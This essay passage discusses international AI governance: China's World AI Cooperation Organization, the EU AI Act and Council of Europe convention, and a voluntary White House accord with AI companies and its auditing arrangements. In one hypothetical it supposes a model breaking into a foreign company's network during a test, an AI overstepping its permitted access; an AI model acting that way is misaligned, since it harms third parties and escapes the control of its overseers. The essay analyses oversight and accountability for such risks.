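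The largest institutional proposal so far is China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which it put forward in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended. None of the 29 belonged to the G7 or the EU, according to The Business Times' *Waico*. By November the number of founding members had risen to 38, and China had become the first to ratify, but the organisation was not yet fully operational, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

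Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* describes WAICO as a project to build infrastructure and skills in developing countries alongside the UN's work. Western governments can reasonably suspect that it will also spread Chinese technology and influence. But WAICO responds directly to what many governments asked for in Geneva, and criticism of Chinese motives will not persuade them unless somebody makes a better offer. China may also face the security objection, since public reports indicated that Beijing was considering export restrictions on its most advanced models.

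### How can companies be bound?

A treaty binds states, which must then pass laws that bind companies. The Council of Europe's convention lets each member choose whether to apply the convention's duties directly to private companies or address the risks from those companies in another way. The EU AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A jurisdiction with a large market can therefore regulate foreign developers without a treaty, although a company might respond by withdrawing its product.

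The United States has relied more on promises. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times article *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable.

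Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and to prevent them from entering other systems in unintended ways. An internal team and an independent outsider each check these controls, and a committee of independent board members receives both sets of findings. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method.

If an outside auditor found that a model had broken into a foreign company's network during a test, the auditor would tell the board committee, which would have to make sure managers fixed the problem. None of the accord's four layers involves the foreign company, its government or even the American government. If the committee did nothing, the auditor could resign, and the public might never learn why.

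Financial auditing shows how such a system could become stronger. Companies choose and pay their financial auditors too, and the collapse of the energy company Enron in 2001 showed how much harm that arrangement can do. Congress responded by creating a board to inspect auditors and making it a crime, punishable by prison, for executives to knowingly certify false accounts. The accord takes its auditor and board committee from corporate law but does not include the penalties.

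In September Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators who are present during training could notice a problem that a yearly audit would miss. But they would depend on the company for access, and a confidentiality agreement could stop them from warning anyone outside it. A law could protect their access and require them to report the most serious dangers to the government.

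Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Defenders of the voluntary approach say that companies can start at once and learn which checks work before legislators make them compulsory. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the accord allows for turning them into law later. Earlier promises also had some effect. Gomes cites the international scientific report's finding that the number of companies publishing safety frameworks more than doubled during 2025, although a published framework is only a plan.

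### Treaties, clubs and voluntary promises

| Route | AI example | Who joins | What members check | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Council of Europe convention | States that ratify it | Each other's reports | Discussion among members, and court cases where national law allows |
| Club | Network of AI institutes | Invited governments | Models that developers share | Possible loss of cooperation |
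| Voluntary promise | White House accord | Six American companies | Their own controls, with an outside auditor | Correction by the board, or public criticism |

Of these routes, only a treaty could give foreign inspectors a lasting legal right of entry. But a treaty does not necessarily create a strong institution. WAICO also rests on one, and its published aims concern cooperation, not inspection. A club can agree faster because it leaves out governments that would object, and if its members make advanced chips, they could punish a breach by withholding chips. But a club without China cannot reassure the United States about Chinese laboratories, and China would see a chip embargo as another attempt to hold it back.

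Voluntary promises are the quickest commitments to make, but they are weakest when keeping them would cost a company the most money. A developer that delays a valuable model because of an auditor's warning may lose customers to one that ignored a similar warning. Governments could reduce the pressure to ignore warnings by buying only from companies that pass the same audit. The United States and China could each apply this rule to their own suppliers without a treaty, and before either trusts the other's auditors.
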